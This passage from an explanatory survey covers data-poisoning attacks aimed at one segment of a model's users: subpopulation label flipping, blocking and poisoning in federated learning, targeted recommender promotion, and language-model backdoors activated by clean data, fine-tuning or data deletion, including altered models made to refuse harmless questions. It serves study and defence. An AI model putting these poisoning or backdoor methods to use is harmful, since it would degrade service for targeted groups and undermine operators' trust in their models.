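In their introduction, Jagielski and colleagues report that 126 poison samples were enough to produce a 74% error rate in one CIFAR-10 segment. Their results table lists 144 samples for that segment, and the lower number seems to come from the smaller network. Both numbers are less than 0.6% of the 25,000 training images.

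Film reviews were harder to attack. At α = 2, the worst-hit segment for the fully trained BERT lost about 51 points, less than the average loss for the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters with half as much poison per record. This may be because people praise and criticise films in much the same words whatever the film, so reviews in different clusters have a lot in common. The experiments don't test this explanation.

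All these attackers knew the architecture of the victim's network and used it for the stand-in model that found the clusters. To test how much this mattered, the team repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with clusters from a different network, ResNet-50. At α = 1, average damage across the worst five segments was 15.7 points, about a quarter of the damage when the attacker knew the architecture. Collateral damage was at most 2 points. The poison was still ordinary label flipping, but the attacker could no longer pick segments that VGG-16 itself separates.

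Oddly, in this last result, four times as much poison made practically no difference: the average damage to the worst five segments was 15.9 points at α = 0.5 and 16.1 at α = 2. The worst segment was also barely worse than the average of the worst ten. If the poison caused all the damage, the damage would be expected to grow at least a little with more poison, as it did on UTKFace. The result is decent evidence that an attacker who guesses the wrong architecture does much worse, but weaker evidence that such an attacker can reliably cause 15 points of damage.

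Targeting a cluster also helped Witches' Brew, a 2021 attack designed to make a model misclassify a fixed list of images rather than a segment. The team gave it lists of 30 CIFAR-10 images from one class, drawn either at random or from a single cluster, and allowed 500 poison samples per attempt. Over 24 attempts with each kind of list, the attack succeeded on 7.2% of the random images and 13.4% of the clustered ones. The method was the same for both, so the difference supports the idea that inputs a network represents similarly tend to be misclassified together.

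### How far this applies to a real customer or region

The groups chosen by attribute resemble a real customer or region, because they exist independently of the model and an operator could look up who belongs to them. The k-means clusters are artificial, but they make good targets because a network already places their records close together.

Targeting clusters is a fair model of an attacker who would accept any victim. The attribute results are a better guide to what a competitor could do if it wanted one particular shop's customers refused. But even those results are for the groups that were harmed most, not for a group chosen in advance.

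However, race and age bands are rather hard to separate for a network whose only input is pixels. A ticket seller with distinctive prices, or one whose name is among the model's inputs, might be as easy to separate as any cluster. None of the study's segments is a merchant or a country, so its results don't show whether this is true. The team removed the native-country column from UCI Adult because it was closely related to other columns.

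### Models that customers train together

Some customers can't share their records, for legal or commercial reasons, but still want a common model. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to a few participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back an update, a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies them and starts another round:

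$$f_t = f_{t-1} + \frac{\eta}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} U_i$$

Here $f_t$ is the model after round $t$, $U_i$ is the update from client $i$, $m$ is the number of clients in that round, and $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the model.

A malicious client can poison its own records, just as it could in a shared pool. It can also skip honest training and send the server any update it likes. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) calls this second approach "model poisoning" and describes it as the stronger attack, because the update need not be one that ordinary training could produce. The server also has less information for detecting an attack, since it never sees anyone's records.

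Attackers can also exploit the network between the clients and the server. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who harms a target population by blocking its clients' messages. The attacker might have broken into a router, or might be a government that controls part of the internet's infrastructure. Such an attacker is well positioned to cut off a population that lives in one place. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants to make a phone keyboard bad at predicting words in a minority language.

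The attack relies on a few clients supplying most of what the model learns about a small group, as may happen when the group is small. Encryption hides the content of the updates but not who sends them, and anyone who joins as a client receives the new model after each round. To find the important clients, the attacker tests each version of the model on some examples from the target population and notes how much the loss fell in that round. Clients that often take part in rounds with large drops are probably the important ones. After about 30 rounds, the attacker starts to block them.

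Severi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and short encyclopedia texts in 14 categories, using 60 or 100 clients, with 10 of them taking part in each round. The target population was always one entire class, such as a single digit, and 9 to 15 clients held all its examples. On the encyclopedia texts, blocking five selected clients lowered accuracy on one category from 53% to 6% even when traffic was encrypted, while blocking five at random had no effect.

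The attack was much less effective on digits. When 15 clients held the target digit and the attacker tried to block all 15, accuracy on that digit fell only from 80% to 71%. The attacker had trouble identifying the right clients. After 70 rounds, about 7 of the 15 it had singled out were correct, compared with nearly 12 for the encyclopedia texts. Severi and colleagues suggest that a model forgets a class faster when the classes are more distinct, which makes rounds without the important clients easier to spot.

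Adding a few poisoning clients made the attack far more harmful. These clients gave their examples of the target class a wrong label, trained on them, and multiplied the resulting update by ten so that averaging over ten clients would not dilute it. The next table shows the results for another encyclopedia category after 300 rounds with encrypted traffic.

| Situation | Accuracy on the target category | Accuracy on all categories |
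|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 96% |
| Five clients blocked | 22% | 92% |
| Five clients blocked and five poisoners added | 0% | 89% |
| The same combined attack, with the server's defences | 95% | 97% |

The target category makes up one-fourteenth of the test set, so losing all 87 points there lowers overall accuracy by about 6 points. That accounts for nearly all of the 7-point fall, so accuracy on the other 13 categories barely fell.

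The server has two defences. Clipping limits the size of each update, which stops a poisoner from multiplying its influence by ten. In UpSampling, the server does what the attacker does and works out which clients help most with the target population, then doubles their chance of being in each round. The helpful clients that the attacker failed to block then make up for the blocked ones.

Clipping alone does not stop these attacks. In one set of tests on digits with clipping in place, accuracy on the target digit started at 80%. It fell to 59% when an attacker who could read the traffic blocked 7 of the 15 important clients, and to 66% with 7 poisoners instead. Blocking and poisoning together lowered it to 40%.

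UpSampling works best when the server has more information than the attacker. In the encyclopedia test, only the server could read each client's update, and accuracy ended up higher than it had been without any attack. This was possible because the category was already short of training examples, which the defence also helps with. When the attacker could read the updates too, the two defences restored accuracy on one digit to only 31%, compared with an original 66%. The server also needs its own examples from the population being protected, so its operator has to identify possible victims in advance.

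The attack is probably easier in these experiments than it would be against a real customer base. If a few clients hold every example of the digit 0, a model trained without those clients can't learn to recognize it. Blocking a merchant would do less harm, because the model can still learn something about fraud at that merchant from fraud at other shops. The work is most relevant to a region with a language or a product that nobody else has.

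Blocking can harm a segment without any false records. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that malicious software inside the training system can do the same. Checking the stored training data therefore doesn't rule out an attack on one segment.

### Pushing products to one group of users

Federated learning suits recommender systems because people's viewing and shopping histories can stay on their own devices. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that promotes chosen items to one subgroup of users, such as health supplements to older people. It uses the same idea as the 2005 attack on horror fans, but the fake users send false updates instead of false ratings.

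The attacker targets everyone who has interacted with all the items on a short list, such as certain medicines and walking sticks. This resembles FeatureMatch, except that the attacker can't see which real users qualify. The fake clients therefore create imaginary users, some who like the listed items and some who like other things. They then send updates that move the promoted item closer to the imaginary target users in the model's internal representation and further from the other imaginary users.

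Yan and colleagues measured success by the share of users whose top five recommendations included the promoted item. On a million film ratings from 6,040 users, their attack got the item to 100% of the target group and 3.8% of everyone else when 0.1% of users were malicious. Some older attacks also reached the whole target group, but they reached everyone else too. On ratings of computer games, their attack reached 100% of the target group and 6.3% of the others.

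The attack was less selective in longer lists. In the top ten recommendations for games, 57.7% of users outside the target group also saw the item. The target groups also seem to have been very small. The percentages for the games target group are nearly all multiples of 1/61, which suggests it had about 61 people out of 3,753. If so, even in top-five lists the item reached around 230 people outside the group, almost four times as many as inside it.

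Overall, the recommendations stayed about as good as before. In the larger film test, a film the user went on to choose appeared in the top ten in 7.83% of cases without the attack and 7.85% with it. In the games test, the share fell from 7.97% to 7.86%. These are averages over all users, so a group of 61 could get much worse recommendations without noticeably changing them. Yan and colleagues don't report how recommendation quality changed within the target group, so the experiment shows that an attacker can single out a subgroup but not how much worse the service became for it.

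## Poison that works only together with the segment's own data

Jagielski and colleagues measured damage by comparing a model trained with poison to one trained without it. Both training sets included the segment's own clean records, so the comparison can't show whether the poison would do harm without them. Usually it would, and the clean records weaken it. In some models, though, poison can be harmless until the segment's own data is added to the training set, so a test before then would find nothing wrong.

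Poison has a selective effect if it harms predictions for one segment but not for others. It has a combination effect if it harms a segment only when that segment's own data is also in the training set. An attack can have either effect without the other. For example, ordinary label flipping against one merchant is selective, but it works even without the merchant's own data in the training set.

### The four-run test

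To detect a combination effect, an operator would train the model four times and score each version on the same unseen inputs from the segment. The base data is everything that comes from outside the segment, without the poison. Let $E_0$ be the error rate after training on the base data alone, $E_S$ the rate with the segment's data added, $E_P$ the rate with the poison added, and $E_{SP}$ the rate with both added. The combination effect, $K$, is the harm the poison does when the segment's data is present minus the harm it does when that data is absent:

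$$K = (E_{SP} - E_S) - (E_P - E_0)$$

The first bracket is the target damage, $T$. The segment's data makes the poison more harmful if $K$ is positive and protects the segment if $K$ is negative.

A positive $K$ can be misleading when the base data contains little about the segment. Suppose people in one region write in a language that nobody else uses, so a model trained on the base data has a 50% error rate on their yes-or-no questions, the same as chance. Adding the region's own data lowers the error rate to 10%. An attacker then adds enough randomly labeled records to bring it back to 50%. Without the region's data, those records do no harm because the error rate is already 50%, so $K$ is 40 points. Yet the region is no worse off than if it had contributed nothing. An $E_{SP}$ higher than all three other error rates is a clearer sign of a combination effect.

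The test also needs more repeated training runs than measuring $T$ alone does. If each error rate varies independently by about 3 points between runs, $T$ varies by about 4 points and $K$ by about 6.

### Why label flipping usually fails the test

Suppose a model predicts whatever label is most common among a merchant's records, and predicts "legitimate" if it has none. A merchant has 100 clean records, 90 legitimate and 10 fraudulent, and an attacker adds 50 poison samples labelled "fraud". With both sets in the training data, "legitimate" is still the most common label, by 90 to 60, and the error rate stays at 10%. Without the merchant's records, the model predicts "fraud" every time and is wrong on 90% of payments. The poison therefore adds no error when the merchant's data is present and 80 points when it is absent, so $K$ is −80. With 200 poison samples, "fraud" is the most common label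 in both cases and $K$ rises to zero, but no amount of this poison makes it positive.

The two sets of labels can even cancel exactly. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, describe a case with two classes, coded $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a loss of $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score for input $x$. A record with label $y$ and a copy with the opposite label together contribute:

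$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

The sum is zero whatever the parameters are, so the pair has no influence on training. Removing the correctly labelled record lets the mislabelled one take full effect. With the loss functions that most neural networks use, the cancellation isn't exact, but correct labels still counteract wrong ones.

The tests on handwritten digits by Severi and colleagues come close to a four-run test. Adding poisoning clients lowered accuracy on the target digit by 14 points when all 15 clients that held it could take part, and by 19 points when the attacker was already blocking seven of them. That makes $K$ about −5. Blocking seven clients removes only part of the segment's data, and a 5-point difference on one digit could be chance, but a larger drop with clients blocked is what one would expect if clean data protects the segment.

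### A model with a 50-record threshold

Requiring a minimum number of records can reverse this. Suppose a shopping platform predicts whether buyers will keep their orders ("yes") or return them ("no"). Once a shop has 50 records, it gets its own rule, which predicts the most common outcome among its records. Until then, the platform uses a shared rule that always predicts "yes". A small clothing shop has 40 records, 25 "yes" and 15 "no", and its future orders will have the same proportions. An attacker adds 20 records under the shop's name, all labelled "no".

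| Training data | Records under the shop's name | Rule the model uses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base data alone | 0 | Common rule, "yes" | 37.5% |
| With the shop's data | 40 (25 yes, 15 no) | Common rule, "yes" | 37.5% |
| With the poison | 20 (all no) | Common rule, "yes" | 37.5% |
| With both | 60 (25 yes, 35 no) | The shop's own rule, "no" | 62.5% |

The poison raises the error rate by 25 points when the shop's data is present and does not raise it when that data is absent, so $K$ is 25 points. The error rate is highest with both sets, so the poison does more than cancel the benefit of the shop's data.

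The shop's records help push the total past the threshold, which makes the model stop using a rule that suited the shop. They also favour "yes", but not by enough to outweigh the poison. If the model instead blended each shop's records gradually with the common rule, only the second effect would remain. The shop's 40 records favour "yes" by ten, so adding them could only make a "no" less likely, and there would be no combination effect.

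Real systems do have cut-offs like this one. Decision-tree software, for example, often lets engineers set the minimum number of records a group needs to have its own rule. But the example also assumes that the attacker can add records under the shop's name. A rival can't normally report results for someone else's account, though fake buyers could place orders and return them.

The effect also depends on the attacker using little poison. Fifty poison samples reach the threshold by themselves, so the error rate is 62.5% with or without the shop's data and $K$ is zero. An attacker who only wanted to harm the shop might as well send 50. Sending fewer would make sense for someone who could send only a few records, or who expected the operator to test new data before combining it with the shop's.

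### Clean data that activates poison

No published experiment seems to have found that poison lowers accuracy for a named customer or region more when combined with that segment's own data. The nearest evidence concerns language models. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that poison samples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when clean data is added.

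In the main experiment, the researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poison samples contained no German. For the clean data, the same model continued similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then further trained (fine-tuned) fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked them ordinary questions.

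Copies of the model trained on only the poison or only clean lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same 5,000 poison samples and 100,000 clean lists together answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the poison alone for as many steps still produced no German. Using 20 times as much poison produced German at most 4% of the time.

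Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that in the poison, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Their simple regression model gives the task a weight $w_t$ and the name a weight $w_m$. If the clean lists match the poison in everything but the name, training amounts to minimising:

$$n_p (w_t + w_m - 1)^2 + n_c w_t^2 + a w_t^2 + c w_m^2$$

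Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poison samples and clean lists. The first term pushes the two weights to add up to 1, which stands for the full German habit. The second pushes the task's weight towards zero, because clean lists involve the task but no German. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task takes up most of each record and the name very little. An ordinary question mentions Michael but not the task, so the strength of the habit in conversation is $w_m$, which works out as:

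$$w_m = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{c}{n_p} + \frac{c}{a + n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these constants, 5,000 poison samples alone give a $w_m$ of about 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean lists raises it to 0.76. The close match to 72% isn't evidence for the model, because they didn't derive the constants from data. But the formula does show how clean data can strengthen poison.

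Unlike in the clothing shop example, if Michael is a customer, the clean data that activates the poison comes from everyone else. A real customer would also have its own clean records, which would carry its name without the bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues don't report a test with clean records from Michael, but adding 5,000 of them to their regression would reduce $w_m$ from 0.76 to about 0.43. The experiment is therefore better evidence that other customers' data can activate poison than that the victim's own data can.

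An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to ordinary classification errors. The team took a small network that already recognised all ten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this figure to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

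For the digits 0 to 4, the patch nearly always made the model classify them as 7s, with or without the clean images. The clean images spread the error to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. Something similar might happen with customers if poison samples mark one region's ticket purchases as fraud. The model would learn from legitimate ticket purchases elsewhere that tickets don't indicate fraud, and might then become more likely to flag anything the region buys. The region's own legitimate purchases would counteract this effect, and nobody seems to have tested whether it occurs.

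The clean data has to resemble the poison quite closely. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. They found the same in an experiment with old bird names. The poison was 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got a name that has fallen out of use. Training on these alone made Qwen3-8B answer him like someone from the 19th century in about 8% of cases. Adding 20,000 clean examples with modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. Modern names for the same species as in the poison worked best, and general instructions had no effect.

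In other studies, clean data merely diluted the poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used short, innocent-looking answers to give language models a hidden bias towards Catholicism. Mixing 2,000 poison samples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poison. The most likely reason for the difference is that nothing in these prompts distinguished the poison from the clean data, so the model had no trigger to learn. Similarly, when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their number lists, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

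Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and the effect depended on the training method. With a simpler optimiser, the number lists produced no German. The poison could also work without clean data if there was enough of it. The other model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poison samples alone, much as 50 would be enough against the clothing shop.

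### Fine-tuning on the customer's own data

Many companies download a published language model and fine-tune it on their own records. An attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until someone fine-tunes it. The customer's own data then activates the harm, as it does with the poison described in this section, but the attacker has altered the model instead of the training data. Each customer also ends up with a separate model, so this isn't an attack on one segment of a shared model.

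In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built such models by simulating a customer's fine-tuning and rewarding bad behaviour that appeared afterwards, while keeping the published version's behaviour normal. In the test most relevant to lost usefulness, they tried to make the model refuse harmless questions. The table shows its refusal rate in percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After maths |
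|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, altered | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 |
| Phi-2, original | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Phi-2, altered | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |

These figures cover all four runs of the test, with the altered model in place of the poison and refusals in place of errors. For Llama-3.2-1B and the maths data, $K$ is $(25.2 - 3.1) - (1.8 - 2.8)$, or about 23 points. For the code data it is only about 1 point. A company that fine-tuned the altered model on maths problems would get a much less useful product, while one that fine-tuned it on code would notice almost no difference. This result is the closest published parallel to a service that gets worse for one customer because of that customer's own data.

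Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that maths data activates the refusals because it conflicts less with them, whereas general instruction data teaches the model to answer questions. They describe their attack as robust to the customer's training choices, but some choices made it much less effective in their own tests. In another test, the altered model inserted a brand name into 43.6% of its answers after fine-tuning on medical questions. That fell to 0.6% when they doubled the step size, and to 8.8% when they trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money.

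The type of fine-tuning data also made a large difference in an October 2026 experiment. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) altered a Llama model so that it would misbehave if someone compressed it or merged it with another model. Although they had not designed it to react to fine-tuning, 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, made it insert a brand name in 71% of answers. Fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, had no such effect. They did not establish which kinds of data reliably activate the behaviour.

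*Regula Sub-rosa*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, describes a backdoor tied more directly to the customer's data. The attacker hides a backdoor for a class that the published model doesn't yet recognise, such as a particular person's face, and it becomes active only if a customer adds that class while adapting the model. Even then, someone must add a trigger to the input, so ordinary images are unaffected.

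### Harm that appears when data is removed

Clean data can also keep poison from working until someone deletes that data. In the earlier example with 90 legitimate records, 10 fraudulent ones and 50 poison samples, the merchant is safe because "legitimate" wins by 90 to 60. If the company deleted 31 of the legitimate records at the request of the people behind them, "fraud" would win by 60 to 59.

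Di and colleagues introduced camouflaged poisoning, in which the attacker contributes poison that would make the model misclassify one chosen image, along with masking records that cancel the poison. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks for the masking records to be deleted, as privacy laws often allow, and the operator retrains without them. This is the opposite of a combination effect, because the extra data suppresses the harm.

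Di and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with poison and masking records each equal to 0.6% of the training data. When the poison worked on its own, adding the masking records hid its effect at least 70% of the time on four network types and about 30% of the time on two others. These rates are rough because each experiment was repeated at most ten times. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which is expected because the attack targeted a single image. In a simpler test with two classes and a linear classifier, accuracy was 81.63% on clean data, 81.65% with the poison, and 81.62% with both the poison and the masking records.

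Deleting any data changes a model somewhat, so deletion itself might activate the poison, whichever records are removed. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) tested this for a backdoor. Removing the same number of random clean records lowered general accuracy by a similar amount, but the backdoor was activated mainly by removing the masking records. When the training data had no masking records, the backdoor was active before any deletion.

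### What the attacker would have to know

Ordinary label flipping requires the attacker to know roughly how large the segment is, because the damage depends on the number of poison samples per clean record. Poison that relies on a threshold requires more knowledge. In the clothing shop's case, the attacker would have to know that there is a threshold of 50 and have a fair estimate of how many records the shop has and how often its buyers return things.

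The estimate can be fairly loose. If the shop has $N$ clean records with the same mix of outcomes, 20 poison samples work when the total reaches 50 and the "no" labels outnumber the "yes" labels:

$$N + 20 \geq 50 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.375N + 20 > 0.625N$$

Both conditions hold if the shop has at least 30 records but fewer than 80. A rival might be able to estimate the number of records that closely from public reviews. The rival's estimate of the return rate has to be more accurate. If buyers kept 75% of their orders instead of 62.5%, a shop with 40 records would have 30 yes records and 10 no records, and the poison would only produce a tie.

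The published attacks vary widely in what the attacker needs. In Di and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs the exact target image and a way to compute gradients on a trained model, for instance by having the training data. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a masked backdoor that the attacker prepares without access to the operator's model. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would need to know the clean data's task type and format, but not the records themselves.

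Gloaguen and colleagues' attacker needs to know even less, and a good guess about the customer's data can backfire. In their brand-name test, they simulated the customer's fine-tuning with four different datasets. The general dataset worked best overall, while each of the three specialised ones worked worst, or nearly worst, when the customer used the same one. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who publishes a model can wait for any suitable customer to download it, an option not open to a competitor who wants to harm one particular shop.

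Testing only the new records or only the shop's records would miss the threshold attack. Clarke and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that checking one part of a training set in isolation can miss effects that appear only after mixing. Removing sources one at a time would give an ambiguous result, because removing either the poison or the shop's own records returns the error rate to 37.5%. The damage would also end by itself once the shop had more than 80 clean records and "yes" won again, so the operator might never learn why the predictions had been bad.

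## Which segments are vulnerable, and whether a learner can resist

Once the clothing shop has 50 records, its rule predicts the most common outcome among them and uses no data from other shops. This is an extreme form of local dependence, which means that a learner's prediction for an input depends mainly on training data from the same segment. With this rule, it is easy to calculate how many poisoned records an attack needs.

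### A majority vote inside each segment

In the earlier example, there are 100 merchants with 1,000 payments each. If 900 of the ticket seller's payments are labeled "legitimate" and 100 are labeled "fraud", and future payments have the same proportions, a model that takes a majority vote among each merchant's records will predict "legitimate" for the ticket seller and be right 90% of the time.

An attacker must add 801 payments labelled "fraud" to win the vote. The model then rejects every payment to the ticket seller, so the error rate rises from 10% to 90% and $T$ is 80 points. $C$ is zero because no other merchant's vote has changed. The other 99,000 payments in the training set don't protect the ticket seller. In general, if $a$ records have the majority label and $b$ have the other, the attacker needs $a - b + 1$ poison samples.

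Local dependence also helps a model predict accurately. Jagielski and colleagues take the idea from Vitaly Feldman, who argued in 2020 that a model has to memorise rare examples to predict well. Many kinds of input appear only a few times in a training set, so the model has only those few records to learn from. A fraud model that ignored the ticket seller's own payments would score them using patterns from other shops. But the sensitivity that helps a shared model serve an unusual customer also lets false records spoil its predictions for that customer.

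Feldman showed that several simple learners are locally dependent, including the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies an input by the labels of the training records most similar to it. His experiments suggest that neural networks are also locally dependent, but he did not prove it.

### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues used this idea to prove that some learners can't be defended against subpopulation attacks. Their theorem rests on these premises:

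- The data consists of $k$ segments that don't overlap, and the learner knows which segment each input belongs to.
- There are two classes. Within a segment, the label is a coin toss with a fixed bias, so the learner only has to choose one label per segment.
- The learner is completely locally dependent, which means that its choice for a segment depends only on the labels in that segment.
- It chooses the label that gives the fewest errors on the training data, which is the majority label.

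The theorem states that for any training set of $n$ records, some attack with at most $n/k$ poison samples leaves the learner with less than a 50% chance of keeping its original answers.

The proof starts with the smallest segment, which can't have more than $n/k$ records. The attacker copies all of them, flips the copies' labels and adds them to the training set. If the ticket seller were the smallest segment, its 900 legitimate and 100 fraudulent payments would gain 100 legitimate and 900 fraudulent copies. That makes 1,000 of each, a tie, so the proof as written falls one record short. An easy repair is to add only wrong labels, which takes $a - b + 1$ records. That is within the limit if at least one record in the segment already has the minority label. If the labels are unanimous, the attacker needs one record more than the segment contains.

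The proof also uses the tie to show a limit on any learner that sees only the segment's labels. It compares this world with a second one, in which 90% of the ticket seller's payments really are fraudulent and the attacker has added flipped copies of those. The training labels are the same in both worlds, so the learner has to behave the same way in each. However it counts the votes, it can't be right more than half the time in both. The learner could assume that fraud is always rare, but that assumption would have to come from outside the segment's labels.

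The theorem's second part concerns data in which one segment is much smaller than the rest. If its share is $w$, a random sample of $n$ records contains about $wn$ from that segment. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that fewer than $2wn$ poison samples are enough with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-wn/2}$. They use a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a random count is far from its average, but the standard version gives only $1 - e^{-wn/3}$. In their example, with 1,000 records and a share of 1%, the correction lowers the guarantee for 20 poison samples from 99.3% to 96.4%. The slip makes little difference, since the exact probability that the segment has no more than 20 records is above 99.8%.

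Both parts describe the easiest target in the dataset. A competitor targeting a particular shop has to overcome that shop's lead, however large.

### Flipping labels that are already there

*Fragile Giants* extends the theorem to every segment, and to an attacker who flips existing labels instead of adding records. Each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the attacker needs about half as many flips as added records. Flipping the labels on 401 of the ticket seller's legitimate payments leaves 499 labeled legitimate and 501 labeled fraudulent.

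According to the extended theorem, flipping $2wn$ labels in a segment with share $w$ succeeds with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-9wn/5}$. The number of flips can't be taken literally, because the segment has only about $wn$ records. The proof relies on the fact that flipping more than half of a segment's labels reverses the majority, and an attacker who can count the records can do that without a probability bound.

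The team also defined learners that are only partly local. Suppose an engineer trains a model many times on the same data and records how often it gives each answer for one record, then does the same for random inputs from that record's segment. The learner is $\delta$-local if the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers is never more than $\delta$. The theorem covers only $\delta = 0$. The team expects much the same behaviour for small $\delta$ but doesn't prove it.

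Satisfying this definition is also not enough to make a model vulnerable. A model that always answers "legitimate" treats all the inputs in a segment alike, so its $\delta$ is 0, but no poison can change its answer. The proof also relies on the learner minimising its errors on the training data and being able to choose a label for each segment.

### What the theorem leaves out

Real models are only partly local. Jagielski and colleagues found some segments hard to attack, and none fell to zero accuracy in their experiments, even with two poison samples for every clean record.

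The damage also builds up more gradually than it would under a majority vote, which would flip all at once when poison outnumbered clean records. When the team trained every layer of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 29.4 points at α = 0.5, when clean records still outnumbered poison by two to one. They lost 61.6 points at α = 1 and 62.7 at α = 2. So poison can do a lot of harm before it has a majority, and even after that the model can still classify a good part of the segment correctly. A cluster may behave more like many small votes, each among the records closest to a given input, but the experiments don't test this.

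The theorem also covers only defences that work automatically from the training data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse and carefully labelled validation set might get around the theorem, if the people who build the set know which segments to include. A defender needs very little trusted data to tell the two worlds apart. If 90% of the ticket seller's payments are legitimate, the majority among five independently checked payments gives the right answer 99% of the time. But it is hard to have five such payments for every segment that someone might attack.

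### Fair learning is hardest for small groups

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked what any algorithm could guarantee about fairness if an attacker controlled part of its training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of what can be learned from random samples.) The attacker controls each record with probability $\rho$ and can't choose which ones, but can replace them with anything. The attacker also knows the algorithm, the clean data and the distribution it came from.

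They measured unfairness mainly as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable prediction. In one theorem, the smaller group has share $w$. For some learning problems, whatever algorithm the operator uses and however much data there is, the attacker has at least an even chance of widening this difference by at least:

$$\min\left(\frac{\rho}{2w},\ 1\right)$$

The comparison is with a fairer model. Both models have the best accuracy available, so an overall score could not reveal the harm.

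If the attacker controls 1% of the records, the added gap is 1 percentage point when the groups are the same size, 5 points when the smaller group makes up 10% of the data, and 50 points when it makes up 1%. The ratio $\rho/w$ is the number of corrupted records per record from the smaller group, which is roughly the poisoning rate, α, so the added gap is about α/2.

More data doesn't help because the attacker again makes two possible worlds look the same. Konstantinov and Lampert prove a related theorem, in which accuracy suffers too, using two rare kinds of input, A and B. In one world, A comes from the smaller group and should get a favourable prediction, while B comes from the larger group and shouldn't. In the other world, A and B are reversed. The attacker adds copies of the rare records with the group and label switched until both worlds produce the same data, so any algorithm picks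 the wrong model in one of them.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases. In that proof, the algorithm can choose between only two models. If it could also choose a model that approves everybody, it could be perfectly fair whatever the attacker did, but that model wouldn't be very useful. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every learning problem, but an algorithm may still do well on a particular dataset. Konstantinov and Lampert found algorithms that, with enough data, come within a constant factor of these limits. The numbers don't apply directly to a subpopulation attack, because a gap between groups isn't the same as target damage.

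### Why position matters more than size

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans looked for the properties that make a segment easy to attack. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight line, or with a flat surface when there are more than two inputs. For each segment, they counted the poison samples needed to make the model misclassify at least half of it.

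They first generated 1,430 artificial datasets with two inputs per record, varying how far apart the classes were and how many labels were random. Clustering the records produced 21,908 segments. The clean model already got at least half of the records wrong in 9,591 of these, which left 12,317 to attack. They then defined 4,338 groups in UCI Adult by up to three attributes, such as occupation and marital status. Of these groups, 2,736 needed at least one poison sample.

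When the clean model was no more than 70% accurate, nearly every segment was easy to attack. When it was more accurate, some segments were much harder to attack than others. In one well-separated dataset, the illustrated attacks needed poison equal to between 5% and 36% of the training set.

These differences could be predicted from how much the loss on the clean training data rises when the clean model is replaced by the best available model that fails the segment. If the rise is small, the attack is easy. The segment's size didn't predict the differences, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the segment. This held for both the artificial data and UCI Adult.

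A segment's vulnerability depends on where it lies among the other data points, as a drawing in the 2019 workshop paper illustrates. A straight decision boundary can cut off a segment at the edge of a cloud of points with few other errors, but not one in the middle, because the correct labels of neighbouring points pull the boundary back. In an example from *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article on the same research, attacking a segment in the middle of a cloud takes more than 800 poison samples.

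A short calculation leads to the same conclusion. Let $\Delta L$ be the total rise in loss on the clean data when training ends with a model that fails the segment, and let $g$ be the most that this switch can reduce the loss on any one poison sample. Training prefers the failing model only if the poison saves at least as much loss as the clean data adds. The number of poison samples, $N_p$, therefore has to satisfy:

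$$N_p \geq \frac{\Delta L}{g}$$

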